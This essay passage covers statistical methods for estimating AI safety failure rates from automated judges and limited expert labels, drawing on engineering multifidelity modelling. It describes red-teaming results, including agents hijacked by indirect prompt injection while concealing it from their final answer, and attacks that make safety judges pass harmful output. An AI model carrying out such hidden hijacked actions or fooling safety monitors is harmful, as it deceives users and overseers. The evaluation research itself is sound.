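In their main experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The expensive rater was itself a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they ran ten times to get a majority verdict. The cheap rater was Gemma-3 4B, a much smaller model they had trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. They set the sampling rates using comparisons between other pairs of models. The method with varying rates reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the budget needed when using the expensive rater alone.

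They also built a more favourable test from the quarter of comparisons on which Gemma was most certain and the quarter on which it was least certain. Varying the rates beat a fixed rate more clearly here, but the method still needed about 50% of the expensive rater's budget for the same 5-point error.

Three other datasets had less encouraging results for varying rates:

- On a question-answering dataset with human labels, varying the rates was only slightly better than the best fixed rate.
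- On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, both methods did much better than expensive labels alone, but about as well as each other.
- On Seahorse, a set of human ratings of summaries, the cheap rater was so poor that the gains were small even when the method used its true errors to set the rates.

On most datasets, knowing the cheap rater's true errors would have saved much more, so the main obstacle was predicting where the cheap rater would be wrong. None of these experiments involved red-teaming or safety specialists, and training a judge to imitate another model is probably easier than training one to match a virologist.

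### Planning before any labels exist

All these formulas require the judge's error or its correlation with the expert, which the laboratory can't measure without expert labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. They tried borrowing the figures from a related dataset, as in the GPT-4 comparison, and they also tried sending the first 200 items to the expensive rater. The later savings from the second method were consistent but smaller in absolute terms. For a safety laboratory, 200 labels may be the whole budget, and with the best judge in the table the entire test needs only 45.

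A smaller pilot may find none of the judge's mistakes. If the judge is wrong on 1% of transcripts, 20 expert labels will reveal no mistakes 82% of the time. The formula would then give a review rate of zero, so experts would review no more transcripts.

Engineers have the same difficulty because they can often do only 5 to 20 pilot runs, as Stanley, Coons and colleagues (2026) note in *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling*. In their simulations with several low-fidelity models, some of the more flexible methods underestimated their own variance by a factor of ten when the pilot was small, while standard multifidelity Monte Carlo gave much more realistic variance estimates. They also developed an adjustment to the measured correlation that guards against the worst of its plausible values. On simulated rocket trajectories with five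 pilot runs, the adjustment reduced the mean squared error by about 8% on average.

Published savings often exclude the pilot from the budget, which *Automated Model Tuning for Multifidelity Uncertainty Propagation in Trajectory Simulation* (2025) describes as the most common approach in the field. Boskovic and colleagues excluded it in their main comparison, reasoning that one pilot served several budgets. For their two satellite-shaped cases, the pilot used nearly three times the budget of the largest estimate that followed. When they counted the full pilot against a single estimate, only the four cases with a simple cube still showed savings.

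A fixed review rate doesn't have to be very accurate. For the judge with an error of 0.01, doubling or halving the best rate raises the cost only from 23.7% to 24.4% of the expert-only figure, and having experts read 1 transcript in 10 raises it to 29%. Misjudging the weight can raise the cost much more. If a laboratory plans for that judge but gets the one with an error of 0.06, keeps the review rate of 1 in 61 and takes the verdicts at face value, the test costs 34% more than using experts alone. With a tuned weight at the same review rate, it costs 28% less than using experts alone. A laboratory with no earlier data can therefore choose a generous fixed rate and tune the weight once it has the labels.

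It can also check the split afterwards. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) shows that at the best split, the share of the variance caused by having few expensive labels equals the share of the budget spent on them. Its experiment used 1,000 prompts and 50 expensive labels. The stronger model that supplied those labels cost about 16 times as much as the judge. The labels took about 44% of the budget, but their scarcity caused about 90% of the variance, so the best share of prompts to label was about 17%, well above the 5% used. With only 5% labelled, the method still ranked systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

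### Sorting by the judge's score

A much older method needs no pilot or correction formula. The laboratory sorts the transcripts into bands by judge score, draws a random sample from each band in proportion to the band's size, and averages the expert verdicts. The judge's scores affect only which transcripts the experts read.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found this hard to beat. They took four datasets that people had already labelled in full, hid the labels, and revealed only those that each method selected. Three datasets recorded human preferences between answers, and the fourth recorded whether answers from 19 question-answering systems were supported by the evidence cited. With ten bands, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the bands already captured most of the information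 in the scores.

Giving more labels to the bands where the judge's scores implied more uncertainty was risky. With 250 labels per system, it cut the error by 49.5% for one of the 19 systems and raised it by 71.7% for another. In the second case, the judge gave every answer in the top band a probability near 100% of being supported, but people found only 77% of them supported. The method had cut that band's labels from 25 to 5. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme usually helped.

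Liu and colleagues also tested an adaptation of Li and colleagues' robust method. It beat random sampling with the same pilot for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the simple banded average for only four. It went over its label budget in about 48% of runs because it controls only the expected number of labels.

Using a pilot to decide how many labels each band should get had mixed results. Averaging the allocation based on the pilot with the one based on scores alone reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but the usual 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. The pilot labels affected how many more labels each band received, and therefore their own weight in the final average. A laboratory that has to report a margin of error is safer fixing the number of labels per band in advance.

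### Why experts need to see some unflagged cases

Laboratories can vary the chance of expert review widely, but it must never be zero. Suppose the judge passes a transcript that an expert would flag. If the chance of review is 1 in 65, the transcript counts as 65 failures when reviewed and none otherwise, which averages to the correct count of one. If the chance is zero, it always counts as none, and no other transcript makes up for the missing failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow only review rates above zero.

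Sending experts only the flagged cases breaks this rule, which is why it would miss more than a fifth of the failures in the running example. If experts read every flagged transcript, the estimate would still be too low, and it would have no sampling error to suggest any uncertainty. Sending experts only the cases where the judge is unsure has the same flaw, because the judge's confident mistakes stay in the estimate.

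Engineers can use either option to estimate the chance of a structural failure. Peherstorfer and colleagues describe one method in which engineers run the high-fidelity simulation only when the low-fidelity one gives a result close to the failure threshold. The method's error depends on how wrong the low-fidelity simulation can be, so engineers need to know that before they can decide which results count as close. In another method, importance sampling, engineers use the low-fidelity simulation to find conditions where failure is likely, sample those conditions more heavily, and reweight the results. The estimate is unbiased however poor the low-fidelity simulation is, as long as every condition that could occur has some chance of being selected.

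The laboratory can likewise favour flagged transcripts without ignoring the rest. The standard formula, Neyman allocation, divides the labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the expert verdicts within it. In the example, 59 of the 200 labels go to flagged transcripts and 141 to transcripts that the judge passed. The passed transcripts get most of the labels, even though only about 1.1% of them are unsafe, because there are more than eleven times as many of them as flagged ones. The standard error is just under 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.2 if experts read both groups at the same rate.

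A laboratory may still want experts to read every flagged transcript so that it can fix the failures they confirm. The estimate can remain unbiased if the experts also read a random sample of the passed transcripts. But reading all 800 flagged transcripts instead of 59, along with the same 141 passed ones, would take 741 more labels and reduce the standard error only from 0.96 to 0.81 points.

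## What happens when the error jumps between similar cases?

Some small changes to a design have large effects. Near the speed of sound, a shock wave can form over a wing, and the air pressure jumps across it. A wing tilted slightly too far stalls, meaning the air separates from its upper surface, lift falls and drag rises. A thin panel under a growing load stays almost flat and then suddenly buckles. If the low-fidelity simulation leaves out such an event or puts it in slightly the wrong place, the discrepancy jumps too, and two nearly identical designs need very different corrections. For example, if the low-fidelity simulation predicts a stall at 9 degrees and the high-fidelity one at 10, the discrepancy may be small everywhere except between those angles, where it is very large.

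Gramacy and Lee (2007) faced this problem in *Bayesian Treed Gaussian Process Models with an Application to Computer Modeling* when predicting the lift of a NASA rocket booster designed to glide back to Earth. They predicted lift from the booster's speed and two angles, using a simulator that took 5 to 20 hours per run. Most of the lift surface was smooth, but it had a sharp ridge at the speed of sound, and they couldn't tell whether the ridge was a true jump or just very steep. Some runs had also converged to a wrong solution, and NASA's engineers warned that this could happen to one of two almost identical inputs and not the other. The study used only one simulator, so there was no lower-fidelity one to correct, but co-kriging fits the discrepancy with the same kind of smooth model that failed on these data.

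### Fitting a smooth curve to a step

Suppose a cheap simulation leaves out stall. Up to 10 degrees it gives the same drag as the expensive simulation, and above 10 degrees it gives 400 counts too little. The engineer makes five expensive runs, at 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 degrees, and finds discrepancies of 0, 0, 0, 400 and 400. A Gaussian process with the usual smoothness setting (p = 2) and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring runs, which is close to the maximum-likelihood value, then predicts:

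| Angle | True discrepancy | Predicted discrepancy | Stated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6° | 0 | −44 | 32 |
| 9° | 0 | 81 | 22 |
| 11° | 400 | 305 | 23 |
| 14° | 400 | 471 | 38 |

The curve starts to climb before the stall and is still too low after it. At 9 and 11 degrees it is wrong by about four standard errors, which should almost never happen if the standard errors are right. Further out, it dips below zero and then overshoots 400, because a smooth curve that climbs this steeply can't level off abruptly.

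The stated standard error is 32 counts both at 10 degrees, halfway between a run with no discrepancy and a run with a discrepancy of 400, and at 6 degrees, halfway between two runs with no discrepancy. The two match because, as Gramacy and Lee explain, the stated error in an ordinary Gaussian process depends on where the runs are and on one overall measure of how much the results vary. A surprising result therefore has no special effect on the stated error nearby.

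The engineer could assume rougher curves instead. With p = 1, the model predicts about 198 counts at 10 degrees with a standard error of 115, so a band of two standard errors includes both 0 and 400. But the standard error at 6 degrees also rises to 115. The band is wide enough to allow for the stall only because it is now wide everywhere between runs.

A model fitted to only five high-fidelity runs can be overconfident even when the error doesn't jump. *Deep Gaussian Processes for Multi-fidelity Modeling* (Cutajar, Pullin and colleagues, 2019) tested several methods on a standard function of four variables, using 30 low-fidelity points and 5 high-fidelity ones. Co-kriging explained 98.5% of the variation, but it scored 465 on a measure that penalises errors that are large relative to the stated standard error, where lower is better. The paper's proposed method was equally accurate and scored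 1.4. A score of 465 implies a typical error of about 30 standard errors, though a few very bad predictions could account for much of that.

### Models that allow for jumps

One remedy is to divide the designs into regions and fit a separate model in each. Gramacy and Lee's treed Gaussian process does this with yes-or-no splits, such as "is the speed above Mach 1.45?". It averages over many possible sets of splits, so its stated uncertainty is higher near a boundary whose location is in doubt.

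In the stall example, a simple model of this kind would put a step somewhere between 8 and 12 degrees. If every position is equally likely, the average prediction is 100 counts at 9 degrees, 200 at 10 and 300 at 11. These predictions are not much better than the smooth curve's, but the standard errors are now 173, 200 and 173, and at 6 degrees the model correctly predicts zero. An expensive run in the middle of the gap halves it, so three such runs would locate the stall to within half a degree. But with several design variables, the boundary is a line or a surface, and the engineer needs runs all along it.

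A full treed model also needs enough runs in each region to estimate how smooth the results are there. Gramacy and Lee had 3,041 runs, many of them on two finer grids that NASA had placed mainly around the speed of sound. *Hierarchical-Hyperplane Kernels for Actively Learning Gaussian Process Models of Nonstationary Systems* (Bitzer, Meister and Zimmer, 2023) starts with 5 random runs from a two-variable version of the same data and uses the model to select the next 120.

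A mixture of local models replaces hard boundaries between the models with gradual ones. The method in *Surrogate modeling approximation using a mixture of experts*, developed for structural design, clusters designs by both their inputs and their results, fits a simple model to each cluster, and blends the models according to how likely a design is to belong to each cluster. *Surrogate models and mixtures of experts in aerodynamic performance prediction* recommends a mixture for aircraft because kriging and similar methods were inaccurate near the speed of sound. Each cluster needs its own data. When data are scarce, an algorithm in *Transfer learning in surrogate modeling with emphasis on aircraft design* (2025) can help by drawing on earlier, related design problems.

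Other methods keep a single model but let the relationship between the two simulations bend. As *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026) points out, co-kriging assumes that this relationship is roughly a straight line. A nonlinear version replaces the constant ρ with a flexible function:

expensive(x) = g(cheap(x), x)

If the low-fidelity simulation jumps in the right place but by the wrong amount, g can learn to enlarge the jump. Cutajar and colleagues extended this approach with a deep Gaussian process, which feeds the output of one Gaussian process into another and fits them all together. In general, this lets the model stretch regions where results change quickly and compress flat ones.

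Flexible models can fail when high-fidelity runs are scarce. Cutajar and colleagues show an earlier nonlinear model making a wrong prediction with high confidence in a region with no high-fidelity data. On a test function with 20 high-fidelity points, that model explained only 31% of the variation, while ordinary co-kriging explained 99.8%. Neural networks have a similar problem. *Assessing the performance of correlation-based multi-fidelity neural emulators* (2025) includes a test on two functions whose jumps are in different places. Adding low-fidelity data brought no obvious benefit when there were few high-fidelity samples, and an improvement began to appear only at 16 and 32 samples.

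Safety verdicts are yes-or-no, so any change in verdict between similar cases is a jump. *Multi-fidelity classification using Gaussian processes* (2019) handles this by giving each case a hidden score, where a higher score means a higher chance of a yes. It links the low-fidelity and high-fidelity scores with the usual co-kriging formula. The verdicts can then jump, but the hidden scores still have to vary smoothly from case to case.

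Booth, Cooper and Gramacy (2023), in *Nonstationary Gaussian Process Surrogates*, compared five methods on a simulation of the drag on the Hubble telescope, with eight inputs and 10,000 training runs. The treed model did best, slightly ahead of a deep Gaussian process. A method that fitted a small separate model around each prediction did worse than one ordinary Gaussian process. They also warn that even a flexible model will not reveal a sudden change without enough data in the right places. A laboratory with 200 expert verdicts has far less data, and it does not know in advance where the error will jump, whereas aircraft designers know to expect a change near the speed of sound.

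### An audit of safety judges

Whether any of these models could help with an automated judge depends on how regular the judge's mistakes are. Schwinn and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They tried 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard red-teaming benchmark, on four open models using five attack methods, including asking directly. People rated a selection of the outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The raters judged whether the model had complied with the request, not whether its instructions would work. Schwinn and colleagues compared these ratings with the verdicts of four specialised judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3.

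They rated 2,370 outputs themselves and paid annotators to rate another 4,272. Their abstract gives the correct total of 6,642, but their introduction gives 6,442. They also describe 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which is the wrong way round. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because they say the number of outputs falls with each step up the scale, which means the top three levels can hold at most 60% of the outputs.

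The main comparison used a balanced set of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful within each combination of model and attack. A coin flip would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text, or 53% according to a figure caption. In a balanced set, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus one, so J was only 0.14 or 0.06.

The averages conceal an irregular pattern:

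- **Attack and model.** When the attacker simply asked, the HarmBench judge was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs but 58% of the larger Gemma model's. An attack that makes one model's outputs hard to judge can leave another's fairly easy.
- **Threshold.** Making a judge stricter or more lenient didn't help much. Given one harmful and one harmless output from Llama, JailJudge scored the harmful one higher between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.
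- **Subject.** Accuracy varied between categories of harm and even more between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 most reliable requests raised the average to 70%, although choosing them by their accuracy on the same data flatters that figure.

More judges would not have solved the problem, because on some requests the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Schwinn and colleagues found that a judge was usually wrong about the outputs that every other judge had got wrong. Three of the judges were right about only 17% to 30% of such outputs.

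This looks more like NASA's badly converged runs than a single clean jump at the speed of sound. A correction based only on the attack method or only on the model would miss how the error varies with the other.

### Why a coin flip can be 96% accurate

The judges may still be useful on ordinary red-teaming output despite these results. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues had people rate only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This removed most of the plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right.

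The effect on accuracy can be very large. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and people find 220 of those harmful and 780 harmless, roughly the proportions in the audit. A second judge classifies 57% of each group correctly, and it correctly passes the 9,000 outputs that StrongREJECT passed. Its accuracy is 57% on the flagged outputs and about 96% on the full set. This may partly explain why earlier studies reported such high agreement between judges and people.

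Even at 96%, the second judge would flag about 461 outputs when only 220 are harmful, so the laboratory's estimate of the failure rate would be more than twice the true rate. The example also assumes that none of the 9,000 passed outputs is harmful, which the audit cannot test because nobody rated those outputs.

Judge errors also changed which attack looked strongest. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs, so more attempts mean more chances for a false alarm. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack (the share of the judge's flags that people confirmed).

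Multiplying by 0.22 is a rough correction. If people confirm 22% of flags, one flagged output gives a 22% chance that the attack worked, but five give about a 71% chance if the errors are independent, so the corrected figure is too low in the second case. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request, which at least makes it more likely that one of them was flagged correctly.

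All four judges date from 2024, and the audit included no frontier model as a judge. Newer judges may well do better, but the advice to test a judge on the outputs of the attack and model in question would still apply.

### Errors in both directions

Multiplying a success rate by precision can only lower it. The audit could not count the harmful outputs that the judges missed, so it was bound to find that they exaggerate harm.

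Judges can also miss many harmful outputs. Schwinn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li, Xu and colleagues in which some attacks on the judge made it label every harmful output as safe. They also cite work showing that small changes in style can make judges miss more harmful outputs.

Other cheap labels can also err in either direction. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge the safety of replies in two public datasets where people had picked the better of two replies. Developers often train models as if the preferred reply were safe and the rejected one unsafe. In one dataset, 82.2% of the preferred replies were judged unsafe, because people had only picked the less harmful of the two. In the other, 87.2% of the rejected replies were judged safe, because people had rejected them for being unhelpful. Treating these preferences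 as safety labels would therefore mark many unsafe replies as safe in the first dataset and many safe replies as unsafe in the second. The judge's errors affect both percentages, but it would have to be wrong most of the time to reverse either result.

Some researchers deal with this by reporting results from more than one judge. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn conversations, gives every success rate separately for two judges. This is useful as a warning, because if two judges put the same outputs at 40% and 70% unsafe, at least one is wrong by 15 points or more. But the gap doesn't show which one, and the true rate may lie outside the range. Song and colleagues also built the benchmark by keeping conversations that their judges had counted as successful attacks, so conversations that tend to set off false alarms were more likely to be included.

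A laboratory can't correct for this with a rule of thumb such as halving the judge's results, because the right correction for one set of outputs may be in the wrong direction for another.

### Predicting one case and estimating an average

When the judge's error jumps between similar transcripts, experts can't use the errors they found in the transcripts they read to predict the error on one they haven't read. The jumping does little harm to a corrected average, which only requires the experts to read a random sample of transcripts.

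If the 10,000 pairs of judge and expert verdicts from the running example were kept intact but randomly reassigned to different transcripts, a transcript's text would no longer help predict whether the judge was wrong. Co-kriging, trees and deep Gaussian processes would therefore all fail. The corrected average from 200 random labels would be exactly as precise as before, because its formula doesn't use the text.

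The same goes for the stalling wing. An engineer who wants the average discrepancy between 0 and 16 degrees can make expensive runs at random angles and average the results. This estimate is unbiased wherever the stall occurs, but it takes many runs to make it precise. The true average is 150 counts, and the standard error is 87 counts with five runs and 19 with about 100. When the discrepancy is smooth, a good model can do far better with the same number of runs, which is why engineers risk assuming smoothness.

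The average also provides less information. A laboratory can use it to estimate that about 4.6% of its transcripts are unsafe, but not to determine whether a particular unread transcript is one of them. It is therefore no use to a filter that has to block dangerous replies one at a time.

### Correcting each group separately

A laboratory can also correct group by group, which gives more detail than a single average but less than a prediction for every case. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divide the cases into groups in advance, for example by type of question. They draw a random sample from each group for human labelling and apply the PPI++ correction with a weight specific to that group. The overall estimate is the average of the group estimates, weighted by each group's share of all cases.

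This is the statistical counterpart of the engineers' partitions, but poor choices do much less harm. A tree with a misplaced boundary makes wrong predictions near it, while poorly chosen groups only make the estimate less precise. In large samples the confidence intervals are valid however bad the judge is. Fisch and colleagues also prove that, with labels spread in proportion to group size, the variance of an estimated average is no higher than without groups. They report considerably narrower intervals in their experiments, and expect the largest gains where the judge's accuracy differs between groups.

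Suppose the 200 labelled transcripts from the running example come from two kinds of conversation, everyday and technical. The totals are the same as before, but the judge now errs in opposite directions:

| | Everyday | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all transcripts | 80% | 20% |
| Expert labels | 160 | 40 |
| Both flag | 5 | 3 |
| Only the judge flags | 10 | 0 |
| Only the expert flags | 0 | 2 |
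| Judge's rate on all transcripts | 8.5% | 6% |
| Corrected rate | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| Standard error | 1.1 points | 3.4 points |

The weight is 0.33 for everyday transcripts, where two-thirds of the judge's flags are false alarms, and 0.95 for technical ones, where every flag in the sample was right. The overall estimate is 4.5%. Its variance is 19% lower than with a single weight, a reduction that would otherwise take about 45 extra expert labels.

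The laboratory may care more about which group is worse. The judge's results show everyday conversations as the bigger problem, but after correction, technical ones look about four times as bad. A single correction to the overall rate would not have revealed this reversal.

Fisch and colleagues also derive the best number of labels for each group. In this example, the technical group should get 55 labels instead of 40, which lowers the variance by only another 3%. A pilot is an unreliable way to find these numbers. Liu and colleagues used pilot labels to cautiously adjust the allocation on human preference data, and the adjusted allocation beat one based on judge scores alone in only one of eight settings.

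The number of labels limits how many groups are practical. If the laboratory split its 200 labels equally across ten groups, each would get 20. With a failure rate of 5%, a group's 20 labelled transcripts would include no failures 36% of the time. Only about two of the 20 would be flagged, far too few to estimate a weight. Using one weight for all the groups helps, and the overall average may still be reasonable. But without the judge, estimating each group's rate as precisely as 200 labels estimate the overall rate would take roughly 200 labels per group, or 2,000 in total.

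The audit suggests that the useful groups may be very small. Five attacks, four models and six categories of harm make 120 combinations. Spread evenly, there would be about 55 of the 6,642 human ratings for each combination, but fewer than two labels for each from a budget of 200 expert labels. A laboratory with that budget has to choose a few broad groups and accept that the judge's errors will still vary within them.

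## What if human testers try inputs that the automated tests never reach?

An expert who rereads an attack program's transcripts gives the laboratory the paired verdicts it needs to correct an automated judge. In most expert red-teaming, though, the expert gets a goal, such as making an AI agent leak a customer's address, and writes new prompts to achieve it. The expert reads each answer and tries a new approach until one works or time runs out.

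### Red-teaming as a search

Because the expert's prompts are new, the laboratory has no automated results on them and can't measure the discrepancy between the two kinds of test. It could run the automated judge on the expert's transcripts to see how the judge's grades differ from the expert's, but that wouldn't show what an attack program would have tried in the expert's place.

Searching for failures also changes the quantity being estimated. A random sample of transcripts estimates an average failure rate, whereas a search shows whether a tester can find a failure with a given amount of effort, and how soon. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", producing examples of bad behaviour without estimating how common it is. One success is enough to show that the behaviour can occur,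 but no number of failed attempts can rule it out.

It is hard to estimate a success rate from experts who search until they succeed. Suppose every attempt has a 5% chance of success and each expert stops at the first one. An expert who succeeds on the second try has a personal success rate of 50%, and one who needs 40 tries has a rate of 2.5%. The average of these personal rates is about 16%, three times the true rate. Dividing all the successes by all the attempts gives about 5%, but only because the chance of success stays constant in this example. Real experts learn from each answer, so the pooled rate also depends on how long they kept going.

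The security company Gray Swan ran a large public search of this kind in late 2025, in which people tried to hijack AI agents through material that the agents read. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the results, and its summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, reports that all 13 models failed at least once. The full analysis, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), counts 464 people, 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer.

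The most and least robust models compare as follows:

| What counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of scenarios with at least one success | 35% | 100% |

Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable on the first count and about three times as vulnerable on the second. Participants also read each reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Across all the models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, but 12.8% of submissions did. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, so none of these figures is the chance that a real attack would work. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

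The rates are also less precise than one would expect from the number of attempts. For agents that use tools such as email, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow would require about 90,000 independent attempts. But a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, and one person's template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Participants averaged 585 attempts each. If any two attempts by the same person had a correlation of only 0.01, the true standard error for the whole competition would be at least 2.6 times what the usual formula gives.

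### Two models that the automated test cannot tell apart

Suppose the prompts that attackers might use fall into a familiar region, which the attack program samples, and an unfamiliar one, which it never enters. The laboratory has corrected the program's results with expert labels and estimates a failure rate of 4.6%. Two models behave identically in the familiar region, but one of them has a serious weakness elsewhere:

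| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the familiar region | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Failure rate in the unfamiliar region | 0% | 60% |
| Corrected estimate from the automated test | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| True rate if 10% of attacks are unfamiliar | 4.1% | 10.1% |

Every correction formula must give both models the same estimate, because all the data come from the region where the models behave the same. More transcripts and more expert labels would shrink the standard error around 4.6% without revealing the weakness. The laboratory usually doesn't know what share of real attacks is unfamiliar. Even if it knew the share was 10%, it could conclude only that the overall rate lies between 4.1% and 14.1%.

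Co-kriging would give a wider margin of error for the unfamiliar prompts if its distance measure placed them far from the data. But the width would still depend on how much results vary among familiar prompts, which may be much less than they vary among unfamiliar ones.

Having experts read some unflagged transcripts would not help here, because the missing transcripts don't exist until somebody thinks of the prompts. If an expert finds one failure in the unfamiliar region, that rules out Model A but doesn't show whether the failure rate there is 60% or 6%, because experts look for prompts that are likely to cause failures.

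### People and programs attacking the same systems

Published comparisons disagree on whether people try inputs that programs miss. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles on a public hacking platform, where some users typed their prompts and others wrote scripts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that people could defeat defences that had passed fixed tests, and also compared people with an automated search on 29 scenarios. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI trained an attack program and ran it against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the Gray Swan scenarios.

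| Comparison | What counts as a success | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | One user eventually solves one puzzle | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Nasr and colleagues | A scenario is broken at least once | 100% together, 75% for the best individual | 69% |
| OpenAI | A scenario is broken | 13% | 84% |

The first row counts each user's whole effort on a puzzle once, however many attempts it took. Only 1.97% of single attempts succeeded. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8. If every attempt had the same 1.97% chance, at least one of 8 attempts would succeed about 15% of the time, and at least one of 472 almost always. The number of attempts alone could therefore produce a larger gap than Mulla and colleagues found.

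Selection affects this comparison in both directions. People had little reason to write a script for a puzzle they could solve in minutes, so they tended to automate the harder ones, which should lower the automated success rate. But the manual group includes visitors who tried a few prompts and left, which lowers the manual rate. The automated group also includes users who combined scripts with manual work. They solved 63.1% of their puzzles, compared with 76.9% for those who used only scripts. Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for successful automated ones.

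In the second row, the answer depends on whether the laboratory uses a crowd or a single tester. The 100% is for a crowd, where a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, while the automated search had one run of up to 800 queries. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat the search, and the other two did worse. A laboratory that hires one red-teamer may therefore get a less thorough test than it already gets from automated search.

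OpenAI's comparison gives the program some advantages. Gray Swan added GPT-5.1 halfway through the competition, so people made fewer attempts on it than on the other models. The program could also test and refine its attacks on the target before submitting one. These advantages probably don't explain a gap of 71 points. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that even GPT-5.5, a general model without the program's training, roughly matched the people when it could write only one attack per scenario.

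Human tests are also not always more expensive than automated ones. Gray Swan's $40,000 prize pool works out at about 15 cents per attempt, or $86 per participant, because the test relied mostly on time that people gave for little or no pay. OpenAI trained its attack program with as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of that kind, though each attack after that costs little. Testers can rank differently on cost per attempt, per hour and per success.

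Automated testers also find attacks that people miss. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that an earlier automated attacker, which it used on its web browser, found strategies that "did not appear in our human red teaming campaign or external reports". OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.6 Sol to resist GPT-Red, and the model now fails on only 0.05% of one class of GPT-Red's attacks. The improvement is real, but it is greatest against the kinds of attack that GPT-Red uses. Training a model against its automated tester may leave it just as vulnerable to other kinds of attack, and the automated score would then be a worse guide to what people could find.

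### Combining sources that have no fixed ranking

Engineers also have sources that are each better in different places, such as the two airfoil programs that Lam and colleagues used. At each speed and angle, they weighted each program's prediction by the inverse of its total variance, including the part set by an expert:

combined = (a / variance of a + b / variance of b) / (1 / variance of a + 1 / variance of b)

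Suppose an attack program's results suggest that 30% of scenarios are breakable and the experts' results suggest 45%. For coding agents, the laboratory assumes the program's estimate is accurate to within 5 percentage points and the experts' to within 10. It therefore gives the program's estimate four times the weight, and the combined estimate is 33%. For virology, it assumes the program's estimate is accurate only to within 20 points, so it gives the experts' estimate four times the weight and the combined estimate is 42%.

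A search mostly underestimates how many scenarios are breakable, because a tester can miss a weakness but cannot invent one, assuming that somebody has confirmed the success. If experts have broken 45% of the scenarios, at least 45% are breakable, and averaging that down to 33% discards failures they have demonstrated. Averaging would be sensible if each tester were as likely to overestimate as to underestimate. For search results, the laboratory should instead count a scenario as breakable if either tester broke it.

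The formula is also right only if the sources' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful for red-teamers, who read about one another's methods. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered the family of attacks with the highest success rate in the Gray Swan competition, so people and programs overlap in what they find and probably also in what they miss. When both fail to break a scenario, the second failure is less reassuring than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

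The method's way of choosing what to run next carries over best. Lam and colleagues first pick the most promising design, then choose which program to run on it by weighing the computation each one needs against its accuracy for that design. A laboratory could likewise have its experts work next on the subjects where the attack program has a poor record, and leave the rest to the program.

### A fixed-effort campaign as the unit of measurement

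A laboratory can restore the pairing by comparing whole searches instead of single prompts, but it first has to define what a search consists of. Chouldechova and colleagues say that a meaningful success rate needs a definition of success, a population of goals, and stated conditions such as the attacker's resources. Their own experiment shows how much one resource, the number of tries, matters. An earlier study had reported that one small model complied with 31% of 160 supposedly harmful requests when sent each one once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times, with no attack method, the model complied at least once with 83%. The best attack method in the earlier study had scored 88%, also with about 50 tries.

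Suppose, then, that one campaign means one expert working for ten hours on one scenario, with fixed tools and a fixed definition of success. The laboratory has 400 scenarios. It runs its attack program on all of them, and the program breaks 30%. It also picks 40 scenarios at random for expert campaigns:

| | Program breaks it | Program fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert breaks it | 10 | 8 | 18 |
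| Expert fails | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| Total | 13 | 27 | 40 |

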